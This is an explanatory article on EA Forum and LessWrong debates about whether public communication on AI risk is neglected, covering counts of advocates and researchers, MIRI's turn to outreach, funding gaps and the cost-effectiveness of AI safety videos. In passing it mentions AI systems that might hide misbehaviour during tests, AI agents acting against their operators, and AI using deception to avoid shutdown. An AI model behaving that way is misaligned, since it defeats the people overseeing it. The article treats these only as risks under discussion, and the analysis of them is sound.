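# EA Forum and LessWrong Debates on Whether AI Safety Communication Is Neglected

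## Neglectedness and the origins of the debate

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. Most people in it do technical research or work on policy. Since 2022 some of them have argued that far too few people work as journalists, writers, video makers or press officers explaining the risk to the public. Others reply that the shortage isn't as bad as it looks, that public attention wouldn't change much, or that clumsy outreach would do lasting damage. The debate has taken place mostly on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong.

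The EA Forum is the discussion board of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. LessWrong is the home of the "rationality community", people interested in reasoning well. AI researchers, nonprofit staff and interested amateurs write on both. Readers comment on posts and vote on them, but their votes don't count equally. According to LessWrong's guide to voting, by jimrandomh and other contributors, a newcomer's strong vote is worth one point and that of a user with 500,000 karma (points earned from other people's votes) is worth 16. The EA Forum also weights strong votes by karma, and has a separate agree/disagree vote that doesn't affect karma. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one user complained that a couple of heavy downvotes can sink a reasonable comment. A high score therefore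 means that established users liked a post, but it doesn't measure opinion across the field.

Four kinds of work come up constantly in these threads. Communicators explain AI risk to people outside the field. Advocates ask the public or officials for a particular policy, such as a pause in AI development. Advocates also communicate, but a journalist who explains AI risk without recommending a policy isn't advocating. Policy staff work out what laws should contain and brief officials on the details. Researchers study the technology itself, especially how to get an AI system smarter than people to pursue the goals its makers intended (the alignment problem). These categories overlap in practice. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, publishes for general readers, asks governments to halt AI development and drafts treaty text. Any count of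 communicators therefore depends a good deal on how the categories are defined.

### What neglectedness means

Effective altruists usually compare problems by three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* page gives the version that Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out in late 2014 and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted:

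- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle units and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. This is the marginal value of the next recruit or dollar, rather than the average value of the people already at work.

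A made-up example shows why a small field can be a good one to join. Suppose that solving 1% of either of two problems does 10,000 units of good, and that a 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of either. Fifty people work on one problem and 1,000 on the other. A new recruit adds 2% to the small field's resources and 0.1% to the large one's. She does 10,000 × 0.1 × 2 = 2,000 units of good in the small field, or 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100 in the large one.

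If the small field's problem were twenty times harder to make progress on, 1% more resources would solve only 0.005% of it. The recruit would then do 10,000 × 0.005 × 2 = 100 units, no more than she would do in the larger field. If the problem were harder still, she would do more by joining the larger field. Small fields are sometimes small because people tried the work and it didn't do much.

The arithmetic also assumes diminishing returns where each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem, so going from 50 people to 100 achieves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the counterexample of a pile of trash in a backyard. Each dollar hauls away about the same amount regardless of how much has already been spent, so it doesn't matter how neglected the pile is. Returns can also increase,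 as when a public campaign achieves nothing until most voters have heard of it. It isn't obvious which pattern public communication about AI follows. The first good explainer probably matters more than the hundredth, but ideas also spread from person to person, and politicians may ignore a worry until it is common.

### The argument in four premises

The case for sending more people and money into communication needs all of the following to hold:

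1. Public understanding of AI risk affects outcomes, through laws, through pressure on companies, or through who joins the field.
2. Few people and few dollars go to improving it.
3. The next person or dollar does more good there than in research.
4. The risk of doing harm is small enough to accept.

People on the forums dispute all of these claims. Some doubt that public opinion will ever restrain a determined AI company. Some say that people who don't post on LessWrong are already doing the supposedly neglected work. Someone could also agree that communicators are scarce and still think that a particular researcher should stay in her current job, or that attention has made AI more dangerous by drawing in money and competitors. Much of what follows is about whether there are few communicators, but a shortage wouldn't settle the other disputes.

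### Before ChatGPT

In 2022 Open Philanthropy ran the Cause Exploration Prizes, a contest for essays on what it should fund. One entry proposed expanding communication about AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a person can do intellectually). It argued that companies worth billions would oppose serious AGI laws, and that a few thousand worried people scattered across the globe couldn't overcome that opposition. It also argued against waiting until the field had agreed on good policies, because it is easier to give people a first opinion than to change one they already hold, and image generators such as DALL-E 2 were about to give many people their first opinion of AI.

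The entry recommended focus groups, pilots and gradual scaling, with research and outreach going on together. It warned of ridicule, party polarisation and public enthusiasm for useless safety policies. It listed those already doing the work: the Existential Risk Observatory, then small and new; Rob Miles, whose YouTube channel on AI safety had 103,000 subscribers; a few podcasts and authors; and the Future of Life Institute, which did some advocacy on AI among other subjects. The list was short, though that is only weak evidence that the field was small, and the author knew of nobody who had rigorously studied public outreach as a strategy.

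The *AGI Safety Communications Initiative*, a 2022 post on the EA Forum, came from a small group who were asking whether to start such a project. They worried about harming the field's reputation, setting research communities against each other, and drawing attention to ways of misusing the technology. They posted mainly to avoid duplicating others' work. They could offer a research space in Oxford and Prague for a few weeks that autumn, and $2,000 to $3,000 a month for someone to run it. In a LessWrong thread on public awareness, one of the group explained the motive: people could now see for themselves what language models such as Google's PaLM could do, so it had become possible to get the public to understand the danger of AGI and governments to plan for it, as with climate change.

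### 2023: the public arrives

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Earlier GPT models had impressed people who followed AI but almost nobody else. After the release, the forum debates about AI safety communication concerned an audience that already existed.

In January 2023 Karnofsky published "Spreading messages to help with the most important century". He thought nearly anyone could help, because very few people understood some of the most important ideas about AI, and a little more awareness "could snowball". This claim of increasing returns is in tension with the diminishing returns behind his own framework. He warned that a person told that AI will be powerful and that rushing to build it is dangerous may absorb only the first point, which is easier to grasp, and then try to make sure the right people build it first. He said he had seen versions of this happen several times.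 He wanted audiences to understand the ideas well enough to discuss them in detail, including why an AI system might turn on the people who built it and why a system that behaves well in tests might be hiding something. He favored repeated contact with people who already trusted the speaker, rather than viral posts. One reader found the piece cultish and complained that it relied on too many of his earlier essays.

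Two public statements that spring did more than any forum post to widen the Overton window, the range of views people can state in public without being dismissed. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. A one-sentence statement followed in May, beginning "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". According to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the May statement's signatories included the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed. Posts collected on the EA Forum's *Public communication on AI safety* page give some idea of the interest. The post about the March letter has 220 points, and a link to a *TIME* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's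 co-founder, asked governments to shut down frontier AI development has 75 comments.

In "Keep Chasing AI Safety Press Coverage", published on April 4, a Forum user called Gil argued that people who knew the subject should accept nearly every interview, because even the biggest stories last about a week. He thought that repetition alone would make the public take the risk more seriously, and that getting a technical detail wrong would do little harm because most readers knew nothing about the subject. He guessed that under a quarter of coverage would be hostile.

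One critic answered that "more coverage is good" could justify spending on any cause, from cancer research to the San Francisco Symphony. Linch, another commenter, questioned whether attention helps at all. He thought extra attention was weakly negative, because people who hear that AI is powerful and dangerous may remember only "powerful", and he pointed out that people worried about AI had founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Gil replied that this time was different because the warnings were reaching new audiences and GPT-4 made them far more convincing. Both relied only on their impressions of the media. The founding of the labs is a real precedent, but the founders came from a small circle of technologists and investors, and it isn't clear how far their example applies to television viewers.

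### Why was nobody ready?

That summer a long-time LessWrong reader asked why, after twenty years of warnings, the alignment community had been so unprepared for the public's interest, with no media training, explainers for every level of education, or contacts in government. The reader admitted that the question relied heavily on hindsight.

Someone who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, said there had been no one to do communication work. Around 2019 the staff foresaw a public feud between researchers in AI ethics and AI safety and had specific ideas for preventing it, but nobody had time. A project to test public messages about extinction risk was dropped for the same reason. Dozens of topics each deserved their own organisation but got about a fifth of one junior person's attention. The commenter didn't think this had been a mistake, because the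 alternative was to take people off better work, such as Toby Ord's writing of *The Precipice*, which officials at the United Nations had read. The point about trade-offs is fair, but the example is slightly odd, since a book on existential risk for general readers is also communication work.

Others answered that in the early 2000s many people had pictured a clever programmer building AGI in a basement and the world changing soon afterwards, which would leave no time for public opinion to matter. Some blamed the culture around MIRI and LessWrong. People there had resisted anything that looked like mass persuasion, and a 2022 contest for short, persuasive arguments about AI risk had caused a row. One commenter thought there was nothing to communicate until somebody had a plan that would work.

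Some users rejected the question. One wrote that public communication had gone well, since leading scientists had signed statements, newspapers were sympathetic, and the British government was funding safety research. A commenter who had spent a year and a half in Washington knew between ten and twenty people working on AI policy there and had met about a hundred more, most of whom spent little time on LessWrong. The questioner came to think that LessWrong had given a poor picture of the field. This is a reason for less confidence in estimates of neglect based on who posts on the forums. But the people in Washington were mostly policy staff, so they are weak evidence of how many communicators there are.

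### Elmore's case for going outside

Later in 2023, Holly Elmore, who had come to AI from animal advocacy, argued on the EA Forum that public advocacy was neglected and promising. She distinguished "inside game", which means working within the system you want to change, from "outside game", which means putting pressure on it from outside through protests, open letters and campaigns. Taking a job at an AI company or advising a government would be inside game. She argued that AI safety had developed almost entirely as inside game because, until that year, nobody outside would have listened.

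She had seen the two approaches help each other in animal advocacy. The Good Food Institute could celebrate the meat company Tyson's investment in a clean-meat startup while the Humane League attacked Tyson on social media. Companies make voluntary promises more readily when the alternative is worse for them. An AI company trying to placate an angry public might likewise welcome outside evaluators it would otherwise keep out.

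Her post is also relevant to the comparison with research. Advocacy uses different skills, so it could bring in new people without taking any from alignment. She hadn't worked on AI safety before herself. Advocacy was also cheap, and at the time she was raising money for little besides her own salary. As historical evidence, she cited abolition, women's suffrage and the campaign against drunk driving, which are all successes picked with hindsight. She conceded that causes are hard to prove in social change, but argued that with stakes this high, advocacy needn't work often.

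Elmore cited polls as evidence that the public was ready. A poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, released in August 2023, found that 76% of American adults worried about extinction risk from machine intelligence and 82% wanted to go slowly and deliberately. Just after the March letter, YouGov had found 58% to 61% in favour of a pause, depending on the wording; the research group Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51%. Support was high for an idea that had been fringe a year earlier, but answering a poll commits people to nothing. One commenter in the "unprepared" thread had noted that for fifteen years the economy and health care had mattered orders of magnitude more to ordinary people than AGI. Elmore's polls are good evidence that people would listen, but much weaker evidence that they would vote or march on the issue.

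### MIRI changes course

MIRI made the most striking shift towards communication. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, believing that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this belief was completely wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on alignment. In late 2020 its leaders judged that their latest research programme had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably now rank above research.

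MIRI gave two main reasons. It had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better than some of its staff had expected. The public had also turned out to be more receptive than they had thought. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI said in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

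This is mostly an argument from tractability, since research had become less promising and persuasion more so. MIRI raised neglectedness in its May 2024 communications strategy, where it described a lack of candid public communication. Many people at more diplomatic organisations agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. MIRI planned to speak bluntly to policymakers, their advisers and the general public, and to leave protests to others. Its main constraint was staff, because few people were excellent writers who also argued carefully and shared its outlook.

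One MIRI staff member dissented in the January announcement, arguing that research was the institute's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and lab leaders were scarcer than philosophical ones aimed at the public. On the EA Forum, a commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only discourage people from technical work.

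MIRI (2025) reported that its communications team had about seven full-time members by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, had published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For 2026, the institute expected to spend $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, much of it about governance. MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, though several members of Congress had said that the book influenced their thinking.

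In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign, with a video meant for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) was glad to see the money go to communication but doubted that the ad would convince newcomers, because it didn't define superintelligence or explain why superintelligence would kill anyone. rcc thought the emotional appeal could persuade viewers only that human extinction would be bad. Caleb Biddulph, another LessWrong user, thought the ad was fine, since plenty of people already distrust AI companies.

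## Talent gaps and comparative advantage

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who work on AI safety communication. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring needs, ends with a list of information that someone should publish, including a 2026 headcount. The last good estimate its author could find was from 2023. The review covers researchers, policy staff, generalists, grantmakers and leaders, but has no category for communicators.

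Anyone trying to show that communicators are scarce therefore has to rely on partial counts, often of something slightly different. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie collected several in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026). He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers about AI risk, and he told readers to discount his argument for that reason.

### Researchers and advocates

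Jason Green-Lowe, who directed a small Washington advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, estimated in 2025 that AI governance in the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. This is the estimate he relies on most. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn, and sorted people mainly by job title. He left out technical alignment researchers, so the imbalance across AI safety as a whole must be larger. He also left out his own ten staff, who he thought would soon need other jobs. He kept the list of names private, which makes the count hard to check.

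Some researchers also brief officials. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming they spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and do it half as well as full-timers. That gives about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still nearly three to one.

The count misses most communicators, though. It includes a communications director at a governance organisation as an advocate, even if she never asks for a law, but leaves out newspaper reporters and people with YouTube channels. The number of advocates could double without anyone explaining AI risk better to the public.

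Green-Lowe cared about the ratio because he thinks governance research works mostly by making advocates more effective. A paper that makes every advocate 1% more effective adds the equivalent of about half an advocate when there are 55.75 of them, but would add fifty if there were 5,000. He compared the present arrangement to having three accountants for every taco truck. His argument is weaker because research also has influence in other ways. Researchers advise companies directly, and a paper can help advocates in Brussels, or in five years' time. Segerie uses one paper, on AI agents that act against their operators' interests, in all his presentations to policymakers. Segerie would like closer to one advocate per researcher, or even three advocates per researcher, but this is a back-of-envelope guess.

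Segerie cites a 2025 count by McAleese of roughly 45 non-technical organisations working on AI safety governance worldwide, with about 500 people. He says only a fifth of them do advocacy rather than research. That is close to the share in Green-Lowe's American estimate (55.75 out of 258.25, or 22%), so the two figures may well have the same source. By comparison, the UN's climate convention has admitted 3,907 NGOs as observers. Segerie concedes that the comparison is loose, since the climate figure includes industry groups, but only a very large correction would close the gap.

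People in the field seem to agree that the balance is off. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for the field's leaders, asked attendees which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources. Segerie notes that advocacy came top, along with policy and governance. Only 15% of respondents picked technical safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen. But the results cover just 59 people, and one commenter guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Respondents may also have wanted more lobbyists rather than more people to explain AI safety.

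*AI safety landscape and strategic gaps* is another sign of what insiders think. Rethink Priorities had commissioned a broad search for neglected interventions, but the reviewer chose to look only at advocacy about existential risk from AI and at making advanced AI go well for animals.

### What counts as talking about the risk?

In April 2025 a LessWrong post, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, expressed surprise that a site so worried about AI had so little on governance and outreach. A reader replied that there was plenty, and judged 34% of a sample of AI-tagged posts clearly relevant to governance and another 12% possibly relevant. A co-author of the post then judged the same sample by title and put the share at 12% to 15%.

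The reader and the author were using different definitions. The reader counted anything with a bearing on policy, including general commentary on AI news that usually has a policy section, while the author counted only posts about policy. Four posts made up 12% of the sample, so it contained only about 33, and reclassifying one would change the result by three percentage points. Neither figure is much evidence about outreach, because a LessWrong post about how to reach voters still reaches only LessWrong readers.

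Segerie had similar trouble with the United Nations. His team searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance for exact words. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader objected that many submissions described the danger in other terms, and used an AI model to check them all. It flagged 108, or 7%, as raising loss of control or something similar. Segerie replied that losing control of an AI system isn't the same as an existential catastrophe. He then reviewed, also with an AI model's help, 64 submissions that his own tool had tagged as discussing AI systems with their own goals. About nine mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

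The count is one, nine or 108, depending on whether it covers a particular word, explicit warnings about humanity's future, or any worry about control. Nine is the fairest figure for testing Segerie's claim that hardly anyone mentions existential risk. The 108 are also relevant, because the reader's examples included the African Union's warning that AI systems might use deception to avoid shutdown, which is close to what Segerie wants officials to worry about.

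Segerie thinks some of the silence is deliberate. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no specific risks because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission. It had also removed the page about risks from its website, which Segerie now considers a mistake. If this is typical, hiring more people won't help much unless they are willing to say what worries them. MIRI made much the same complaint about diplomatic organisations in 2024.

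### Which audience is neglected?

Communicators could be scarce for one audience and plentiful for another. A 2026 post on the EA Forum applied importance, neglectedness and tractability to three audiences. The author had looked for a rigorous comparison, failed to find one, and offered these ratings as personal judgement:

| Audience | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
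| General public | High, but mostly through policymakers | High | Uncertain |
| Policymakers and regulators | High and direct | Medium | Medium to high, given access |
| Staff at leading AI companies | Very high per person | Low | Low |

Segerie rates tractability low for AI company staff because they already know the arguments, and competition and commercial incentives stop them from acting. The one exception Segerie sees is that employees could press their chief executives, who can get a meeting with almost any head of state, to speak more candidly in those meetings.

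Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, argued for directing advocacy at the public. He drew on a paper about changing opinions, which distinguishes persuasion (giving people new beliefs) from framing (changing how much weight they give to beliefs they already hold). Persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and the first attempt matters most. Ruthenis thought that machine-learning researchers, Washington officials and people who argue about AI online had all heard the case and taken sides. He thought most other people hadn't heard it, and that many assumed programmers write chatbots line by line and understand how they work. He suggested reaching them through comedians, newspapers and popular podcasts, and perhaps through a 2028 presidential candidate who would run to raise the subject rather than to win.

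Commenters disputed both halves of this. One said that researchers change their minds about AI risk all the time, and should, because the evidence keeps changing. Another pointed out that many ordinary workers have bosses who make them use AI tools that don't work, so anyone who tells those workers that AI is improving fast sounds like their boss.

Segerie would rather talk to officials. He wants to reach the 100 to 1,000 people who do most to set, enforce and report on AI policy, and he estimates that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. His evidence is largely his own meetings. CeSIA helped bring about a 40-minute French video on superintelligence that got five million views, and some people in the administration talked about it. But he says CeSIA's concrete policy wins came at the end of face-to-face conversations. Policymakers may also be easier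 to reach than people in the field assumed. According to *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, the advocacy group ControlAI emailed British MPs and peers without an introduction, got 60 meetings, and persuaded 20 of the people it met to sign a statement on extinction risk.

Some of the disagreement comes from geography. Ruthenis was writing about Washington a month after a change of government, while Segerie mostly meets Europeans and staff of international bodies. Still, later events count against Ruthenis's claim that talking to junior American politicians was useless. By mid-2026, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023.

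Several of Segerie's readers doubted that the two audiences could be separated, because elected officials need votes. He answered that polls had long shown majority support for AI regulation and the White House had largely ignored it. Public opinion may only influence officials once people care enough about an issue to vote on it. In 2025, about 1% of respondents named AI when Gallup asked an open-ended question about the country's most important problem.

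### Who should switch?

Whether a particular researcher should move into communication depends on what she would give up, which is where comparative advantage comes in.

Take two invented people. In a year, Ada can produce 10 units of research or 6 of communication. Ben can produce 2 of research or 5 of communication. Ada is better at both. But each unit of communication costs Ada about 1.7 units of research (10 ÷ 6), and it costs Ben only 0.4 (2 ÷ 5). Compare the two ways of dividing the work:

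- Ada researches and Ben communicates: 10 units of research, 5 of communication
- Ben researches and Ada communicates: 2 units of research, 6 of communication

Putting Ada on communication gains one unit of it and loses eight of research. Ben should be the communicator.

Comparative advantage determines who should switch first, but not how many people should switch. If a unit of communication is worth less than 0.4 units of research, Ben should do research too. If it's worth more than 1.7, even Ada should communicate. People who call communication neglected are making a claim about how much it is worth relative to research, and they need empirical evidence to support it.

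The example also assumes that Ben's five units are worth having. If an official can't follow an explanation, it does no good, and five muddled explanations don't add up to a clear one. Suppose Ben's work falls below the standard at which it helps. His five units are then worth nothing, and he should do research, where he can at least add two, or find other work. If somebody has to communicate, it will have to be Ada, at a cost of ten units of research. (Ben could also do harm, which would make matters worse.)

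A reader of *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* thought that a decent share of researchers below the top tier should move into advocacy if they met a minimum standard and could find openings. Segerie replied that the standard is lower than people assume and that opportunities are abundant. MIRI's trouble finding good writers suggests otherwise. The standard probably varies a lot by task. Another commenter wanted everyone in AI safety to spend eight minutes calling their representative's office. Most people could do that, but far fewer could write a book that a senator's adviser would finish.

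### Training programmes and jobs

If advocacy draws on different skills from research, as Elmore argued, the field could recruit communicators without drawing people away from research. However, it mostly recruits researchers. In August 2025 a graduate of Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people not yet at university, wrote on the EA Forum that six months of further applications had led nowhere. The graduate counted more than twenty full-time AI safety fellowships, of which only three were for non-researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. Someone at the 94th percentile for research might be at the 99th for government or advocacy work, but would fail to get into a research fellowship and might conclude that there was no other way into the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of people due to finish research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500,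 and gives a guess of several hundred for policy and governance.

The graduate also cited a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, who ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit for. A commenter with long hiring experience objected that leadership and policy expertise aren't communication skills. This commenter would rather hire a researcher and teach her to manage people, because teaching a manager enough technical understanding to set priorities is much harder. The graduate conceded the point. The argument for hiring researchers applies only partly to communicators, because a spokesperson needs to be able to answer technical follow-up questions but a video editor working from a researcher's script doesn't.

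Experienced people have also found it hard to enter the field. In interviews published in 2026, thirteen professionals with an average of 15 years' experience called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A communications executive with more than twenty years' experience wrote on the Forum that people kept telling her the field needed communicators, but that she saw little sign of it in the job listings. She was told that organisations do advertise their vacancies and most applicants fall short. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* has similar anecdotes about generalist posts that attract hundreds of applicants but almost nobody the employer wants.

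Plenty of people are willing to work in AI safety communication, but employers consider too few of them able. Employers may be causing some of this shortage. Several interviewees described screening questions about which events candidates had attended and whether they knew the community's vocabulary, which are poor tests of whether someone would make a good press officer.

Many organisations don't treat communication as a craft. A researcher who interviewed 31 representatives of organisations working on existential risk found that only a minority had a strong communication strategy. Others gave the work to untrained staff with different main jobs. Many described their audience as reasonably intelligent, reasonably well-educated adults, and many tested drafts on friends and family. Some said they couldn't afford a dedicated communicator. These organisations have no post for an experienced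 professional and nobody to teach a researcher who switches to communication. Training more communicators won't fix that without funding for their salaries.

### Journalists

Reporters who cover AI won't appear on any list of AI safety staff, however much they write about the risk, because they work for newspapers. The ratios of researchers to advocates therefore can't show whether journalism about AI is neglected. To find out, you would have to count the reporters who cover AI and look at how much time their editors give them.

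The Tarbell Fellowship tries to increase the number of journalists who cover AI by training them and placing them in newsrooms. Comparative advantage makes this attractive, since the field loses no research when a reporter moves to AI from another subject. The reporter also already has many of the skills that AI safety organisations struggle to teach.

But a reporter can't do an advocate's job. An advocate starts with a policy and tries to win support for it, while a reporter has to be free to find that a safety group exaggerated its results or that a company's safeguards work. Segerie wants to judge advocacy by how many people it persuades. By that measure, a reporter who exposes a bad argument for AI risk has failed, and readers would have good reason to stop trusting her if they learned that anyone was judging her that way.

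Journalists can also tell the field things it may not want to hear. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises AI safety for traditionally excluding the public by design and keeping discussion among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach. Donors who fund more reporting on AI because they fear the technology will have to accept some coverage of themselves.

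## Funding gaps and cost-effectiveness

More funding can only fix a shortage of communicators if good projects lack money. Segerie's main example in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* is the Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe's advocacy group, which failed to find enough funders. He calls its strategy sound and its numbers impressive. He doesn't know why grantmakers turned it down, and acknowledges that they may have had good reasons.

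Segerie suspects that grantmakers have carried over a habit from research, where most of the value comes from novelty, and so mark down an advocacy proposal if somebody else already does something similar. But officials rarely change their minds after one conversation, and he thinks they take a warning more seriously when several unconnected people give it. Senior colleagues have told him that an institution was already covered when only one person had spoken there, once, in 2023. He doesn't say how many groups repeating the same message would be too many, though a grantmaker would need some idea of that.

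Michael Dickens, who wrote the Rethink Priorities landscape report, also thinks advocacy is much more neglected than technical research. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he most wants to fund groups that campaign for a halt to frontier AI development. He likes media outreach, though it isn't one of his favourites, and he declined to judge video projects because he had no good way to evaluate them. He had given $10,000 to a group that tests messages on the public, but gave no more because he wasn't sure how far the work could grow. His views are good evidence that advocacy needs money, but much weaker evidence that communication does.

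### What the largest funder pays for

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's biggest funder. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 EA Forum post, reported that only three of the 158 grants Coefficient Giving's AI fund made in 2025 were for policy work. A commenter named several more, each above $1 million, including one to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The post's author had searched the grant list for the word "policy" and agreed that this wasn't a robust method.

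The post has better evidence on lobbying. American charities can lobby only to a limited extent, and donors to groups that can lobby freely get no tax deduction. The AI industry spent more than $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest safety group that can lobby freely spent $310,000. One commenter replied that advocacy groups with charitable status are short of money too, so the tax rules probably don't explain much.

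An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, had answered the general complaint in an earlier forum thread. The employee wrote that the foundation was keen on communication and advocacy but had taken a while to hire people who understood the opportunities. The employee also thought the Center for AI Policy was doing good work, though it had a short track record, and said that Open Philanthropy was sometimes the wrong funder for a good project. A critic replied that outsiders could see the foundation wasn't funding the best-known advocacy groups but couldn't tell why.

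The staffing explanation looks sincere, since Coefficient Giving has advertised for a programme officer to help build the AI governance field's capacity for strategic communications. It also invites proposals for media and communication work. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice about that programme, puts the average grant at around $300,000. MATS's *Coefficient Giving* page says the technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. Nobody in these threads gives a comparable total for communication, but Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder, does pay for explainers and journalism. The gap seems to be widest for groups that make contentious political demands.

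The funding gap may not last. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, thezvi (2025) expected that a lot of money might soon become available as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic became able to sell their shares.

### Counting viewer-minutes

What would more money buy? Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to put a number on it. They began with YouTube because its figures were the easiest to collect. A viewer-minute is one minute of a video watched by one person, and they adjusted it for quality:

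quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × message alignment

They divided the total by cost. They counted unpaid work at its market rate and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors. Where creators didn't send data, they mostly assumed that the average viewer watched a third of a video. The last three terms are judgements:

- Audience quality is 1 for a randomly chosen human being and higher for people with more influence. An audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
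- Fidelity compares a minute of the video with a minute of an average Robert Miles video. If you would give up one minute of Miles for four minutes of the other video, its fidelity is 1/4.
- Message alignment runs from 1, for the message you most want people to hear, to −1 for its opposite.

A commenter applied the formula, without the judgements, to *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film about superintelligence. The film had 507,000 views, which gives about 4.56 million viewer-minutes (507,000 × 27 × 1/3), or 228 per dollar if it cost $20,000. That amount is a prize the film won and may differ from its production cost. If the film cost half as much to make, the number of viewer-minutes per dollar would double.

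The weights matter even more. If the film has a fidelity of 0.5 and an alignment of 1, it gets 456 per dollar with the audience score of 4 that the estimate gave to Rational Animations, an animated channel, and 1,368 with the score of 12 that it gave to Miles.

The figure of 12 for Miles came from an informal poll. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of them at a San Francisco venue and a local social event, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and TikTok clips about AI risk, objected that Miles was simply the earliest and most recognisable. The three career changes matter, but a poll like this can't measure how influential a channel's typical viewer is.

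Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote existing videos would buy about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10. The best results came from AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, which earn money from their audiences, and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes.

Rational Animations ranked eighth in cost-effectiveness despite having the most views. It had spent about $4.4 million, which Abramovitch said was more than everyone else combined, and Open Philanthropy had supplied at least $2.8 million of that. The channel also ranked eighth without the quality weights, so its low rank was mostly due to its high spending.

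Several creators found mistakes in the cost-effectiveness estimate. Trazzi said it was off by a factor of ten on his TikTok viewing and overstated his costs, and that correcting both would raise his result from 18 minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch defended the cost figure because it included everyone's unpaid weeks. Trazzi then accepted that figure and still got 160 minutes per dollar. Miles pointed out that the estimate left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile, and that including them would raise his viewing time roughly fourfold. For the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Abramovitch had used the 17 million views of the institute's whole channel instead of the podcast's own views, about one million.

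Errors this large could easily change the order of the list. The advantage over paid promotion is probably real for the best channels, but the estimate averages only channels that survived. It leaves out how often new channels fail, which anyone deciding whether to fund one needs to know.

### From attention to belief

Dickens thought a viewer's hundredth minute was worth far less than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok came first with 217, and the next channel had 36. Abramovitch replied that nobody acts because of a one-minute video. Both points seem right, but they favour different channels, so a donor has to decide what the videos are for before relying on a ranking.

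Trazzi's longer reply, *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, proposed counting the actions viewers take. A video by Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel, repeatedly urged viewers to email their representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. A collaboration between Rational Animations and ControlAI got 1.4 million views but, Trazzi believed, led to far fewer emails. At the smaller channel's rate, it would have produced 35,000 emails. Trazzi conceded that counting actions can also be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

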